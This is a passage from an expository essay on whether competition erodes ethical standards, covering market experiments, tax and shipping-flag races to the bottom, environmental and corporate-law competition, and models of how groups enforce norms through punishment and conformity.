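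In these experiments, strangers competed online for small stakes, so the average effect may not apply to firms or colleagues. The average also combines very different kinds of competition, so the effect could be very large in markets like FULL, where anyone can replace anyone else, even though it is small on average. However, the FULL result comes from only one kind of market, although the researchers repeated it with several groups. A better test of the replacement excuse would have many teams design their own experiments that vary how easy people are to replace.

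### When competition might change nothing

People in these experiments mostly chose whether to take or refuse a harmful deal, but a firm can also change what it sells. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) show in *The Morality of Markets* that, under certain conditions, the strength of competition does not affect how ethically such a firm behaves.

Suppose patients would each pay €5 more to see a doctor who writes false sick notes. An honest doctor can keep her patients by charging €5 less. Honesty costs her €5 a visit however many rivals she has, so she stays honest if being honest is worth more than €5 a visit to her. Stronger competition makes it easier for patients to leave, but it also lowers fees, so she loses less when they do. In the model, these two effects cancel out exactly.

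In general, let *a* be how ethically a firm behaves, *c*(*a*) its cost per unit, and φ(*a*) the discount that buyers would need to accept that behaviour. Let α*W*(*a*) be the value that the owner places on the good done by each unit. Suppose the firm changes *a* and adjusts its price so that buyers find the offer just as attractive as before. Its sales then stay the same, so the owner chooses *a* to maximise α*W*(*a*) − *c*(*a*) − φ(*a*), which gives

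α*W*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + φ′(*a*).

This condition does not depend on the number of rivals or the demand for the firm's product. The result holds only if the cost of ethical behaviour and the owner's concern for its consequences both grow in proportion to sales, and the firm can change its price freely.

Fixed prices change the result. Suppose a regulator sets the doctor's fee, she earns €30 a visit, and being honest is worth another €6 a visit to her. If she would lose ten of her hundred patients by refusing to write the notes, she prefers to refuse, because 90 visits at €36 are worth €3,240 to her and 100 visits at €30 are worth €3,000. If competition is stronger and she would lose forty, the remaining 60 visits are worth only €2,160, so she writes the notes. If patients preferred honest doctors, stronger competition would encourage honesty instead.

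The result also fails for firms that can barely cover their costs. If competition lowers fees until a dishonest doctor earns €3 a visit, an honest one who charges €5 less loses €2 a visit and eventually has to close, however much she values honesty. Dewatripont and Tirole conclude that very ethical firms and non-profits may have to copy less ethical rivals. They would rather shield those organisations from intense competition than weaken competition everywhere. The theory is compatible with Alexander's claim that firms with no slack can't keep values that raise their costs. Even when honest doctors can stay in business, they earn less per visit, so dishonest practices may expand faster. Ponthière and Stevens similarly argue in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025) that competition helps less ethical suppliers drive out highly ethical ones.

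Buyers also need to know how each firm behaves. Baland and Ferroni (*Do market forces erode moral actions?*, 2026) change the model so that buyers see only an industry's average conduct. If one of ten firms improves, the average rises by only a tenth as much, so the firm pays the full cost of its improvement but receives about a tenth of the extra price buyers would have paid if they could see it. With a hundred firms, it receives about a hundredth. More competitors therefore mean less ethical behaviour when buyers care about ethics. When buyers prefer unethical behaviour, more competitors mean more ethical behaviour, because a firm that cuts corners gets only part of the reward. In both cases the owner's own values still count, so behaviour doesn't fall all the way to what a purely selfish firm would choose.

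### Trade and fairness towards strangers

Most of the available evidence suggests that societies with more trade show more concern for others. Bartling and colleagues point to a comparison of societies around the world by Henrich and colleagues (2010), which found that those more involved in markets tended to show more concern for fairness. If markets steadily wore down people's concern for others, we might expect the opposite.

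In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke (2023) looked for the same pattern in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. He measured the importance of markets by counting concepts related to trade and money in each society's stories, and used similar counts for moral concepts. One of his measures compared universal values such as justice and tolerance with group-based ones such as family and obedience. Societies that scored one standard deviation higher on markets scored 0.40 higher on universal values, 0.41 higher on trust and 0.29 higher on helpful rather than selfish behaviour. The pattern also held between societies less than 100 kilometres apart, which makes it harder to attribute to differences in climate or regional history. But the correlations are modest, with markets accounting for about 5% of the variation in universal values that remains after adjusting for continent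 and the number of recorded stories.

Enke's word counts ignore context, and a story that mentions justice does not show that its tellers were just. The market scores and moral scores come from the same stories, so a tendency to record certain kinds of story could affect both. However, Enke checked the market scores against separate ethnographic records and found that they agreed.

Experiments in Greenland avoid some of these problems by comparing people within the same villages. Among 543 people in 13 villages, those who took part in markets behaved more morally towards anonymous strangers than those who didn't. People outside the market economy treated fellow villagers better than they treated strangers, while market participants treated the two groups more equally. Differences in wealth, childhood or religion didn't appear to explain the result, but people weren't assigned to markets at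 random.

A correlation like this could arise because trade teaches people to deal fairly with strangers, or because people who already do so find it easier to trade. Enke thinks both happen. He looked for an effect of markets by using differences in trade that came from ecological diversity and nearby historical trade routes, which presumably didn't depend on a society's morals. He calls this evidence tentative. In a review of research on moral universalism, he describes an emerging consensus that moral differences between groups partly reflect the kinds of cooperation their economies require.

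These findings are evidence against the idea that exposure to markets generally destroys concern for strangers. They are much weaker evidence about intense competition, because a society can trade widely without putting its traders under much pressure. The norms involved may also have developed over many generations, perhaps partly through competition between groups, whereas traders in FULL abandoned a norm within an afternoon. Both results could be true if trade encourages fairness towards strangers in general but particular markets still give people strong reasons to ignore it.

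## Do governments and industries lower their standards to compete?

Unlike the traders in these experiments, companies can sometimes choose the rules they operate under by moving to a jurisdiction that suits them better. This gives governments a reason to undercut each other. Critics have accused governments of doing so on company tax, ship registration, pollution and company law, but the record differs a great deal among the four.

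### Company tax

Suppose investors can earn 5% a year after tax anywhere in the world, and a small country starts to take one percentage point of their return. Investors pull out until the remaining projects earn 6% before tax. They still earn 5% after tax, so the tax costs them almost nothing. The country's workers bear the cost through lower wages, because they have less machinery to work with. A government that understood this would stop taxing capital. The legal scholar Revesz (1997), in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, describes a model with this result by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which competing jurisdictions tax capital only enough to pay for the public services it uses, such as police and fire protection.

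Tax rates on company profits have fallen since 1980, but the average has levelled off well above zero. The Tax Foundation, a US research group, puts the average statutory rate at 40.18% in 1980 and 23.58% in 2025. Figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, cover a different set of places and show the average falling from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.7% in 2019. According to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026), it then stayed at about 21.2% from 2020 to 2026. In 2025 eight countries raised their rates and five cut them.

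Revenue went up while rates came down. Across 135 jurisdictions in the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues*, company tax brought in an average of 2.5% of GDP in 2000 and 3.5% in 2023. Dividing revenue by the tax rate gives a rough idea of how much profit the tax reached:

2000: 2.5 / 0.280 ≈ 8.9% of GDP
2023: 3.5 / 0.212 ≈ 16.5% of GDP

If taxable profits had stayed at 8.9% of GDP, the lower rate would have raised only about 1.9% of GDP. These figures are approximate because the averages for rates and revenue don't cover exactly the same countries, but taxable profits clearly grew a lot.

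One reason is that governments abolished or reduced many tax reliefs when they cut their rates. According to the Tax Foundation, this generally made up for the lost revenue. The profits of multinationals have also grown strongly, and much of the rise in the average came from poor countries, where company tax rose from 0.8% to 3.1% of GDP. Competition may still have cost governments money. A 28% tax on 2023 profits would have raised about 4.6% of GDP if companies had earned and declared the same profits at that rate, which is doubtful.

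A country's size probably matters too. A government that halves its tax rate breaks even only if its taxable profits double. A small island can double them by attracting a small share of the world's profits, but Germany or the United States can't. This fits the rates in 2025, when the G7 countries averaged 28.61% and the fifteen jurisdictions with no general company tax were all small.

### A minimum tax of 15%

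In 2021 more than 140 countries agreed on rules for a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose a French group earns €100 million in a tax haven that charges nothing. Leaving aside an allowance for local staff and buildings, France can collect the missing €15 million. If France doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. The group pays €15 million whatever the haven does, so the haven may as well collect the money itself.

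The tax agreement solves the problem that broke the pact on Alexander's lake, where a farm outside the pact earned more than the members did. A haven that stays outside the agreement just loses revenue to the countries inside it. Bermuda had promised companies an exemption from new taxes until 2035, but it introduced a 15% tax on large multinationals from 2025. According to the Tax Foundation, 15 of the 33 jurisdictions with no company tax or a rate below 15% had adopted a top-up tax by then.

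The United States withdrew its support in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied such taxes to American profits, according to the accountants PKF Littlejohn. In June the G7 offered to accommodate the American system, and in exchange US lawmakers dropped a proposed tax aimed at foreign measures they considered unfair, according to RSM US's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises*. On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced that 147 members of the negotiating group had agreed to the resulting "side-by-side" package. It exempts corporate groups based in qualifying countries from the two rules that let foreign governments collect the tax a haven doesn't charge. The exemption covers financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026, and RSM noted that only the United States qualified when the package came out.

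American groups still owe any top-up tax that a haven itself charges. But if the haven stops charging it, only the United States can collect anything in its place, through its own minimum tax. Havens can therefore use low taxes to attract American companies again. In *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Milin and Georges regard the compromise as flawed but better than abandoning the minimum tax.

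Governments have also found ways to compete within the agreement. The Tax Foundation reports that some are considering refundable credits for multinationals, which would let a country charge 15% and refund part of it.

### Ships that can choose their country

A ship has the nationality of the country whose flag it flies, and that country's law governs its safety, crew and pollution. A Greek-owned ship once flew the Greek flag almost automatically, but now the owner can pay a fee to register it in Liberia, even if it will never go there. Critics call such registrations flags of convenience. Liberia gets the fee, and if the ship sinks, any oil it spills will probably reach another country's coast. We might expect such registries to keep loosening their rules.

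*Evading Corporate Responsibilities* (Vuillemey, 2020) documents shipowners' move to flags of convenience. The flags on a list kept by an international federation of transport unions covered 30.4% of the world's fleet by carrying capacity in 1980 and 55.1% in 2019. On a broader list, flags of convenience rose from 19.6% to 82.3% of container ships.

The share of the fleet under flags of convenience could have risen because owners switched flags, or because owners who already used such flags bought more ships. Vuillemey followed 1,715 large ships over their whole lives and compared each ship and each owner with itself over time. By that comparison, the use of flags of convenience was 12 to 13 percentage points higher in the 2010s than before 1990. Owners did change their behaviour, but this increase is much smaller than the fleet-wide one, so purchases by owners who already used these flags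 probably contributed too.

Cost seems to have been a motive. Owners were more likely to adopt a flag of convenience when freight rates were low. They were also more likely to do so in the three months after losing another ship at sea, though that result is only marginally significant and does not hold when the broader list of flags is used. As ships aged, each new flag tended to come from a country that had ratified fewer maritime conventions.

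This is evidence that owners seek out lax registries, but not that registries relaxed their rules to attract them, because Vuillemey counted the conventions each country had ratified by 2020 and not how the number changed. The clearest sign of a race among registries is the arrival of new ones. Among the scrapped ships he followed, the share that changed flag in their last three months rose from zero in 2005 to 63.6% in 2018. Palau, a Pacific country with fewer than 20,000 people and less than 0.001% of the world's fleet, supplied 59.5% of these last-voyage flags in 2019. Nearly all the ships ended up on beaches in Bangladesh, India or Pakistan, where several workers die each year taking ships apart and toxic waste runs into the sea. So competition can lead to very low standards even if no established registry lowers its own, because a new registry can open with lax rules.

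Ships that are still trading face inspections that Liberia does not control. Twenty-six European countries and Canada inspect a share of the foreign ships that enter their ports and detain the worst. DeSombre found in *Flagging Standards* that open registries came under pressure to raise their standards when governments and other organisations shut low-standard ships out of the benefits of trade. Traditional maritime states lowered theirs somewhat, and the two groups converged at a level in between. The United States may add to the pressure. Its maritime regulator began investigating foreign flagging rules in May 2025, and Global Financial Integrity notes that the regulator can charge ships up to $1 million a voyage or ban certain cargoes.

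Ports have power over shipowners because an owner who changes a ship's flag still has to reach the same customers. This may also explain why the laxest flags found their market in ships making their last voyage, because a ship on its way to the breakers will never need to enter Rotterdam again. Since the end of 2018 the European Union has required large ships under its members' flags to be recycled at approved yards, but an owner can avoid the rule by changing the flag first.

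### Factories and smoke

Revesz disputes the argument that environmental rules invite the same race. According to that argument, states want jobs and tax revenue, and factories want rules that cost little to follow, so each state should offer weaker rules than its neighbours. Revesz argues that a state competing for factories is selling the right to locate there, and that competition among sellers is usually good.

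Suppose that relaxing a smoke rule would raise wages in a town by €3 million a year. If the residents value the cleaner air at €2 million a year, they gain by relaxing the rule, and this is not a race to the bottom. If they value it at €4 million, they will keep the rule, whatever the next town does. In the Oates and Schwab model, every jurisdiction makes this comparison and sets the standard that is best for its residents.

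The result depends on the town taxing the factories no more than the services they use are worth. If weaker rules also brought in firms that paid an extra €2 million in tax, the town would give up clean air worth €4 million for €5 million in wages and tax. But the town gains that tax revenue at the expense of other towns. If they all relax their rules to win it, none gets more than its share, and each has given up clean air worth €4 million for wages worth €3 million. Since most governments tax company profits, the conditions for a race are probably common.

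Revesz accepts that states can end up with rules that are too weak, but he thinks the rules can also end up too strict, for example when a state has so much to offer that firms will put up with almost anything. He adds that a national minimum wouldn't end the competition, because states that can no longer compete on pollution rules could compete on other regulations or on taxes. The refundable credits that followed the minimum tax fit this argument well.

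If weak environmental rules attracted a lot of industry, polluting factories would cluster in places with such rules, which economists call pollution havens. The evidence for these havens is weak. Pollution control is a small part of the cost of running most factories, and a factory also needs workers, suppliers and roads. Officials may still respond to a company's threat to leave, even if the company would never have carried it out.

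Studies of American states disagree about whether officials lower their standards to compete. In earlier work, the political scientist Konisky found little evidence of a race, because the states that should have been most exposed to competition were no more likely than others to behave as the theory predicts. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, reached a different conclusion from 35 years of data on how states enforced federal rules on surface mining and air pollution. In a race, a state follows its rivals when they become more lenient but has no reason to follow them when they become stricter, and Konisky and Woods found a lopsided pattern of this kind. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, also found that economic competition helped to spread state laws that forbid agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires.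 Together, the later studies make it hard to argue that states don't race at all, but they don't measure how much dirtier the air became.

### The California effect

Competition can also raise standards. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers did not want to lose such a large market, and it was often cheaper to build one model that met California's limits than to build two.

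Suppose clean equipment adds $100 to the cost of a car, and a separate dirty model costs $20 million a year to design and build. A company that sells 300,000 cars a year outside California would spend $30 million a year to make them all clean, so it builds both models. Then other states that account for half of those sales copy California's rule. Making the remaining 150,000 cars clean costs only $15 million a year, so the company drops the dirty model, and drivers in states that never passed the rule get cleaner cars too. The company also has a reason to support a national standard, which would raise costs for any rival that still sells dirty cars.

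Exports can spread standards abroad in a similar way. Saikawa, in *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards*, cites research by Prakash and Potoski in which countries adopted a voluntary environmental management standard when their main export markets had done so. But the effect is strongest for standards an inspector can check on the product itself. California can test the exhaust of an imported car but can't tell from the car how much waste the factory poured into a river.

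### Delaware and its shareholders

William Cary argued that because managers choose where a company incorporates, a state that wants their business, such as Delaware, will favour them over shareholders. Delaware had plenty to gain, since company fees supplied an average of 17% of its tax revenue between 1966 and 2000. The legal scholar Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that if Delaware let managers exploit shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in its companies. Those companies would find it harder to raise money, and eventually someone would buy one cheaply and replace its managers.

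Romano (2014), in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux*, sides with Winter. She has little doubt that states compete. A Delaware court ruled in 1985 that directors had breached their duty by approving a merger without informing themselves properly. By 1987, 35 states had reduced directors' exposure to lawsuits. According to records from several of them, the aim was to stop companies leaving for Delaware.

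To find out who benefits when companies change their legal home, researchers have measured how share prices moved when the change was announced, compared with the movement expected from the rest of the market. Romano reports that all eight such studies found a rise, averaging 1.28%. If managers were moving to exploit shareholders, prices should have fallen.

Comparisons of Delaware companies with others are less clear. One study found that Delaware companies were worth about 5% more relative to their assets, but a later one found a smaller advantage that had vanished by the end of the 1990s. The advantage may have existed only because better companies chose Delaware.

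Winter's argument is weakest for hostile takeovers, because a manager who is about to lose his job anyway has little to fear from a low share price. More than forty states have laws that make such takeovers harder, often passed at the request of a local company that was facing one. Investors still had some power. When Pennsylvania passed an especially severe law, share prices fell and large investors pressed companies to opt out. Most of the state's public companies did, and hardly any other state copied the law.

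Share prices also leave out the effects on people who don't own shares. Romano thinks company law has no significant effect on outsiders, and that shareholders are therefore the right people to study. But Brandeis was worried about outsiders. A law that helped giant companies crush independent shopkeepers could raise share prices, and would then count as a success in these studies.

Delaware has recently come under pressure from states that offer managers more protection. In early 2024 one of its courts struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla, and the company moved its incorporation to Texas. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts 33 sizeable public companies that left Delaware between January 2024 and July 2026, mostly for Texas or Nevada, and five that moved in. Delaware's legislators responded to the pressure in March 2025 with a law that, according to ISS-Corporate's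 *DExit*, changed the balance of power between shareholders and management. Their response looks much like New York's response to New Jersey in the 1890s.

The evidence does not yet show that shareholders have lost. The SMU Cox Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* examined 47 recent announcements of a move and found an average price change of −0.22%, which could easily be chance. The reported figures imply a margin of error of a little under one percentage point, so they are consistent with a small loss but not with a gain as large as the earlier average.

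But Winter's mechanism works only if shareholders can remove the managers. In six of the twelve companies that left in the first half of 2026, a single shareholder held more than a third of the votes. At Dell, Michael Dell held 78%. Outside investors can sell their shares in such a company, but nobody can take it over without the controlling shareholder's consent. Where ownership is spread more widely, shareholders can still block a move. In June 2026, a proposal to move Archer Aviation to Texas won only 31% of the vote.

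### What decides the direction

| | Who bears the harm | How they can respond | What has to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company tax** | Taxpayers in other countries | Their governments can collect the missing tax | Profits, often only on paper |
| **Ships in trade** | Crews and foreign coasts | Ports can detain the ship | A registration |
| **Ships on their last voyage** | Workers and coasts near the breaking yards | Very little | A registration |
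| **Local pollution** | Residents | They can vote | A factory |
| **Company law** | Mainly shareholders | They can sell, or vote if no one controls the company | A charter |

The four areas differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of any one factor, and contrasts within a single area are more informative. They suggest that mobility affects the speed of a race more than its direction. A company can change its legal home with a vote and some paperwork, yet most of the evidence is that shareholders did not lose by it. American states found a way to weaken the limits on smoke from power stations, even though the stations can't move.

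The Clean Air Act of 1970 set limits on pollution in the air within each state. A state could meet them by letting its power stations build taller chimneys, which sent the smoke to the next state. According to Revesz, the country had only two chimneys taller than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. Revesz therefore supports federal rules for pollution that crosses state borders, although he rejects the general race-to-the-bottom argument. Adler (2013) likewise expects competition between states to improve policy only if they can't push the costs onto others.

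The people who bear the harm also need to know about it, and publicity can backfire. In 2018 Norway's state pension fund excluded several large shipping companies because their old ships were scrapped on beaches. An owner who fears such publicity can recycle ships properly or sell them to a middleman, who changes their names and flags and takes them to the same beaches. Vuillemey thinks many owners did the latter.

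A market that companies can't afford to leave can protect people who have no other way to respond, as ports do for foreign crews and California did for drivers in other states. The countries behind the minimum tax gained similar power by acting together, since few multinationals could avoid all of them. But a government with a market big enough to enforce a standard on companies can also refuse a standard that other governments want. The United States obtained an exemption because it was too important for the other countries to exclude.

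## How can a group enforce a norm that its members would gain by breaking?

A port can turn a ship away, and France can collect the tax that a haven doesn't charge. Many groups have no member with that kind of power and no court to appeal to, so a norm lasts only if the members enforce it on one another. They can stop cooperating when someone breaks it, or they can punish that person.

### Repetition and reputation

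The reasoning that gave Alexander's fish farmers a selfish reason to filter also works in general. Suppose two neighbours can help each other once a week. Helping costs the helper *c* and is worth *b* to the other, where *b* is larger than *c*, and each stops for good once the other refuses. If *d* is again the chance of continuing, here for another week, helping is better than accepting help once and refusing to return it if

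(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) > *b*, so *d* > *c*/*b*.

In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, the biologist Nowak (2006) gives a rule for direct reciprocity, in which people return help to those who helped them. Cooperation can last only if the chance of another encounter is greater than *c*/*b*, where *c* is what the helper gives up and *b* is what the recipient gains. If neighbours help each other weekly, and an hour of one's work saves the other three hours, the chance of another week must be more than one in three. A similar rule applies when people help strangers who are known to have helped others: the chance of knowing a stranger's reputation must be greater than *c*/*b*. That may be easy in a village, but in a town where people know the reputation of one stranger in fifty, help would have to be worth more than fifty times what the helper gives up.

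### Why large groups are harder

A *d* of about 0.30 was enough for the fish farmers even though there are a thousand of them, but the size of a group causes other problems.

One problem is that a single broken filter can set off everyone's retaliation, and a large group has more breakdowns. If each owner has a 1% chance of letting a filter break in a given month, ten owners will get through the month without a breakdown 90% of the time. A thousand owners will do so about once in 23,000 months. The owners could agree to overlook the first ten broken filters, but then up to ten of them could pollute on purpose without triggering retaliation.

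Cooperation is also harder to start in a large group. Suppose that a tenth of a population will cooperate as long as everyone else in their group does, and that groups form at random. In a pair, one of these people has a one in ten chance of having a like-minded partner. In a group of ten, the chance that all nine others are like-minded is one in a billion.

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the environmental scientist Peter Richerson modelled reciprocity in groups in 1988. *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) reports that such models predict natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten, unless the members are closely related. *Hunter-Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation* uses a more realistic model, in which small groups belong to larger ethnic and linguistic ones. It finds that the earlier work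 was too pessimistic, but that cooperation still evolves only if the groups are small and relatedness is at the high end of what researchers have measured. In *When is bigger better?*, Powers and Lehmann (2016) complain that theorists often credit large-scale cooperation to mechanisms that would quickly stop working as groups grew.

### Thirty cents from each owner

An owner who switches a filter back off to protest against a polluter also hurts 998 people who did nothing wrong, whereas punishment can target the polluter alone.

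An owner who leaves the pact gains $299 a month. If each of the other 999 owners makes him lose 30 cents, he loses $299.70 and would have done better to stay. The larger the group, the less each member needs to do. With ten thousand owners, three cents each would cancel the same gain.

But punishing people takes time and may provoke retaliation. Suppose an owner has to pay 10 cents to make a polluter lose 30 cents, an example of costly punishment. An owner who runs her filter but never punishes anyone saves 10 cents each time somebody pollutes, and she still gets clean water. She is a second-order free rider, someone who obeys a norm but leaves others to enforce it.

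If she is the only one who stops punishing, polluting still doesn't pay, because the 998 remaining punishers take $299.40 from a polluter. If two owners stop, the polluter loses $299.10, which is still enough. If three stop, he loses $298.80, and polluting pays again. Under payoff-biased imitation, owners copy those who save money by not punishing, so punishers become rarer until free riders return. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes the same sequence. The owners now face a dilemma over ten-cent punishments instead of $300 filters. The smaller amounts turn out to be important, but each owner still gains by not punishing.

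Small groups can sometimes avoid the problem. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) found that punishers can persist if one person gains more from everyone's cooperation than she loses by single-handedly forcing all the others to cooperate. This might be true of four households sharing a well, but a single fish farmer can't police 999 others.

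Second-order free riding would also disappear if punishers lost nothing by punishing. In *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989), the group expels anyone who defects. Members may doubt this threat, because shrinking the group may also hurt those who remain, but it can sustain cooperation even when everyone knows which round will be the last. Henrich and Boyd think it is unrealistic to assume that punishers lose nothing, and even a small loss brings back second-order free riding. They are also not satisfied with assuming that a state does the punishing, because people cooperated before there were states.

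### Punishing people who don't punish

Boyd and Richerson's other solution is to punish second-order free riders too. Suppose the owners on the lake adopt a rule that everyone must filter, and must punish anyone who breaks the rule. An owner who saves 10 cents by not punishing a polluter has broken the rule herself, so she loses $299.70 when the others punish her. Anyone who doesn't punish her has broken it too. If nearly everyone follows the rule, no one gains by breaking any part of it. Boyd and Richerson call such strategies moralistic, and found that they can be stable in large groups if the punishment is severe enough.

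Henrich and Boyd doubt that people really punish those who failed to punish those who failed to punish, and so on without end. They call the infinite series cogent but say it "seems like a mathematical trick". Yet a single simple rule, "Have nothing to do with a traitor, or with anyone who deals with one", covers every level. The harder practical problem is knowing who failed to punish. A neighbour may be able to smell a polluted lake, but is much less likely to know that somebody three farms away decided not to punish the polluter.

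### "Or anything else"

The most important part of Boyd and Richerson's result is that moralistic punishment can make any behaviour stable, including one that harms everyone who takes part in it.

Suppose a different rule requires each owner to throw away $299 worth of fish every month and to punish anyone who doesn't. An owner who kept the fish would gain $299 but lose $299.70 in punishment. So the owners all follow the rule, though every one of them would be glad to be rid of it, and together they throw away $299,000 worth of fish a month.

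The benefit of filtering does not affect whether the filtering rule is stable. Clean water reaches every farm, including the polluter's, so he gets the same benefit whether or not he obeys, apart from the $1 that his own filter returns to him. He compares only the cost of obeying with the punishment for disobeying. The same is true in Henrich and Boyd's model, where each contribution produces a benefit *B* that the group shares equally. *B* cancels out of the difference between what cooperators and defectors earn, so the norm would be just as stable if *B* were zero.

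Alexander's imaginary country of electric shocks could last in the same way. Ricón expected private agreements to end the system, but they would be riskier under a moralistic version of the rule, because a cousin who heard one suggested and did nothing would be guilty too. They might still work among people who trusted each other enough, since no one else would know.

The result helps explain why norms differ so much between societies. If punishment can stabilise almost any norm, two groups with similar needs can adopt and keep very different rules about food, marriage or dress. The philosopher Sripada, in *Punishment and the strategic structure of moral systems*, argues that punishment explains compliance with moral norms better than reciprocity does, and cites this diversity as support. Reciprocity can sustain fewer norms, because the threat to stop cooperating only deters people who benefit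 from the cooperation. It would not work on the lake, where nobody benefits from the others throwing away fish.

Punishment can explain why a norm persists but not why it is good. If a norm has lasted for centuries, its enforcement works, but that is little evidence that anyone is better off for it. Punishment can keep a valuable standard from eroding in a race to the bottom, even when each member would gain by dropping it, provided that the group arrived at that standard and not a worse one.

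### A little conformity

Henrich and Boyd avoid the endless series of punishments by assuming that people copy the majority and also copy successful people. Even a very weak tendency to copy the majority is enough.

In the model, members of a group first decide whether to contribute to a shared benefit. They can then punish those who didn't contribute, then those who failed to punish, and so on for a fixed number of stages. Someone who means to contribute or punish occasionally fails to by mistake. Afterwards, people compare what they did at each stage with what others did, and may copy the others.

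Suppose each person in a group of 20 gives up 10 to contribute and makes a mistake 1% of the time. Punishing someone takes 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target, so a person punished by everyone else loses about 60. If nobody punishes, contributors end up 10 behind non-contributors, and contributing could survive only if the tendency to conform were as strong as the tendency to copy successful people. Henrich and Boyd think that is extremely unlikely, because no useful new practice could spread in a population that conformist.

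When nearly everyone contributes and punishes, someone in a group of 20 fails to contribute by mistake about once every five rounds, so a punisher loses only 0.2 a round on average. Members have to punish a non-punisher only when one person fails to contribute and another then fails to punish them, so the average loss is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. At the next stage, the loss is a fifth of that. In the model, people's response to a difference in earnings depends on its size relative to the largest difference possible, which is about 60 once there is punishment. Dividing each loss by 60 therefore gives how strong conformity must be to sustain punishment at that stage.

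| Behaviour | Average cost per round | Strength of conformity needed, relative to copying success |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing, if nobody punishes | 10 | 1 |
| Punishing non-contributors | 0.2 | 1/300 |
| Punishing those who don't punish them | 0.04 | 1/1,500 |
| Punishing those who don't punish *them* | 0.008 | 1/7,500 |

However weak conformity is, at some stage it outweighs what people gain by not punishing. Once people reliably punish at that stage, anyone who fails to punish at the stage before is worse off. The same reasoning applies to each earlier stage, back to the original contribution. People therefore only need to follow the majority on whether to punish at a stage that almost never comes up, not on whether to contribute.

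Conformity can also make up the difference when the expected penalty for breaking a norm is smaller than the gain. Henrich and Boyd suggest this could be why Americans pay more tax than the risk of a fine would justify, and why people wait in line or bother to vote.

The result depends on slips being rare across the whole group. With a thousand members and the same error rate, there would be ten slips a round, and punishers would lose ten times as much at each further stage of punishment as at the one before it. The figure of 1/300 for ordinary punishment would not change, because the model measures losses relative to the largest possible loss, which grows with the group. But real people would probably notice that they were punishing someone ten times a round instead of once every five rounds.

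A group in which nobody contributes or punishes is also stable in this model, and conformity helps keep it that way. Henrich and Boyd rely on selection among groups to explain why cooperation would become common.

### Waiting for enough volunteers

In the models so far, a lone punisher among defectors loses a great deal by punishing all of them, and she changes nothing. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, point out that people seldom punish alone. Anthropologists find that people gossip first, check that others agree, and then act together.

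Their model has groups of 18 that last an average of 25 periods. At the start, people who are willing to punish can signal that they are. Signaling lowers a person's payoff enough that bluffing isn't worthwhile. If enough others signal, the punishers contribute and together punish anyone who doesn't. If too few do, they give up, having lost only what it took to signal. The punishers' total loss from punishing also shrinks as more people join in. One person punishing alone would lose 6, two would lose 3 between them, and six would lose 1 between them.

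Second-order free riders exist in this model, but they don't take over. Suppose punishment requires at least four volunteers. In a group with exactly four, if any one of them quit, punishment would end and so would everyone's cooperation, so each has a selfish reason to stay. In a group with seven, a volunteer would do better to quit and let the other six punish. The number of punishers in the population settles where the advantage of volunteering in some groups balances the disadvantage in others. The lake example is similar. When only 997 owners are willing to punish a polluter, the pact would fail if any one of them quit, so each is better off paying 10 cents to keep it.

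If the members of a group are unrelated, punishers can persist once they are common enough but can't spread when they are rare. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles then assumed that group members were slightly related, with a relatedness of 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups (full siblings are at 0.5). If a contribution produced four times as much benefit as the contributor gave up, rare punishers could spread, as long as they needed no more than three others to join them. Four punishers in a group of 18 were enough to achieve about two-thirds of the possible gains. If a contribution produced only twice as much benefit as the contributor gave up, rare punishers still couldn't spread.

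Relatedness matters because the willingness to punish is inherited in the model. If people instead learned it from others in their group, that might also make members resemble each other, but the figure of 0.07 would no longer apply.

The model also lets only cooperators punish, but in some experiments people punish those who cooperate. On the lake, polluters could organise too, and punish anyone who installed a filter. According to *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators*, a reply by McCabe, coordinated punishment no longer spreads once defectors can use it too. This is a serious objection to the 2010 model as an account of how cooperation began. It matters less for a norm that already has wide support, because the people who break it are then too few to organise much of a response.

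### How groups leave a stable norm

If punishment and conformity can stabilise bad norms as well as good ones, it matters how a group can escape a bad one. The economist Peyton Young studied this in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), using coordination problems. In his model, people know only some of what others did in the past. They usually choose the best reply to what they know, but occasionally make a mistake. The mistakes usually die out, but once in a long while enough of them happen together to make a different convention the better choice, and the whole population switches.

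In the earlier railway example, each type of track pays better once more than half of the builders use it. Suppose instead that someone who builds wide track beside a narrow neighbour earns 0 instead of 1. If *p* is the share of builders who choose wide track, those builders now earn 4*p*, while builders of narrow track still earn 3 − *p*. Wide track therefore pays better only if *p* is above 0.6. Suppose also that there are ten builders, and that each chooses the track that pays better given what the others built in the previous round, with a 5% chance of choosing wrongly.

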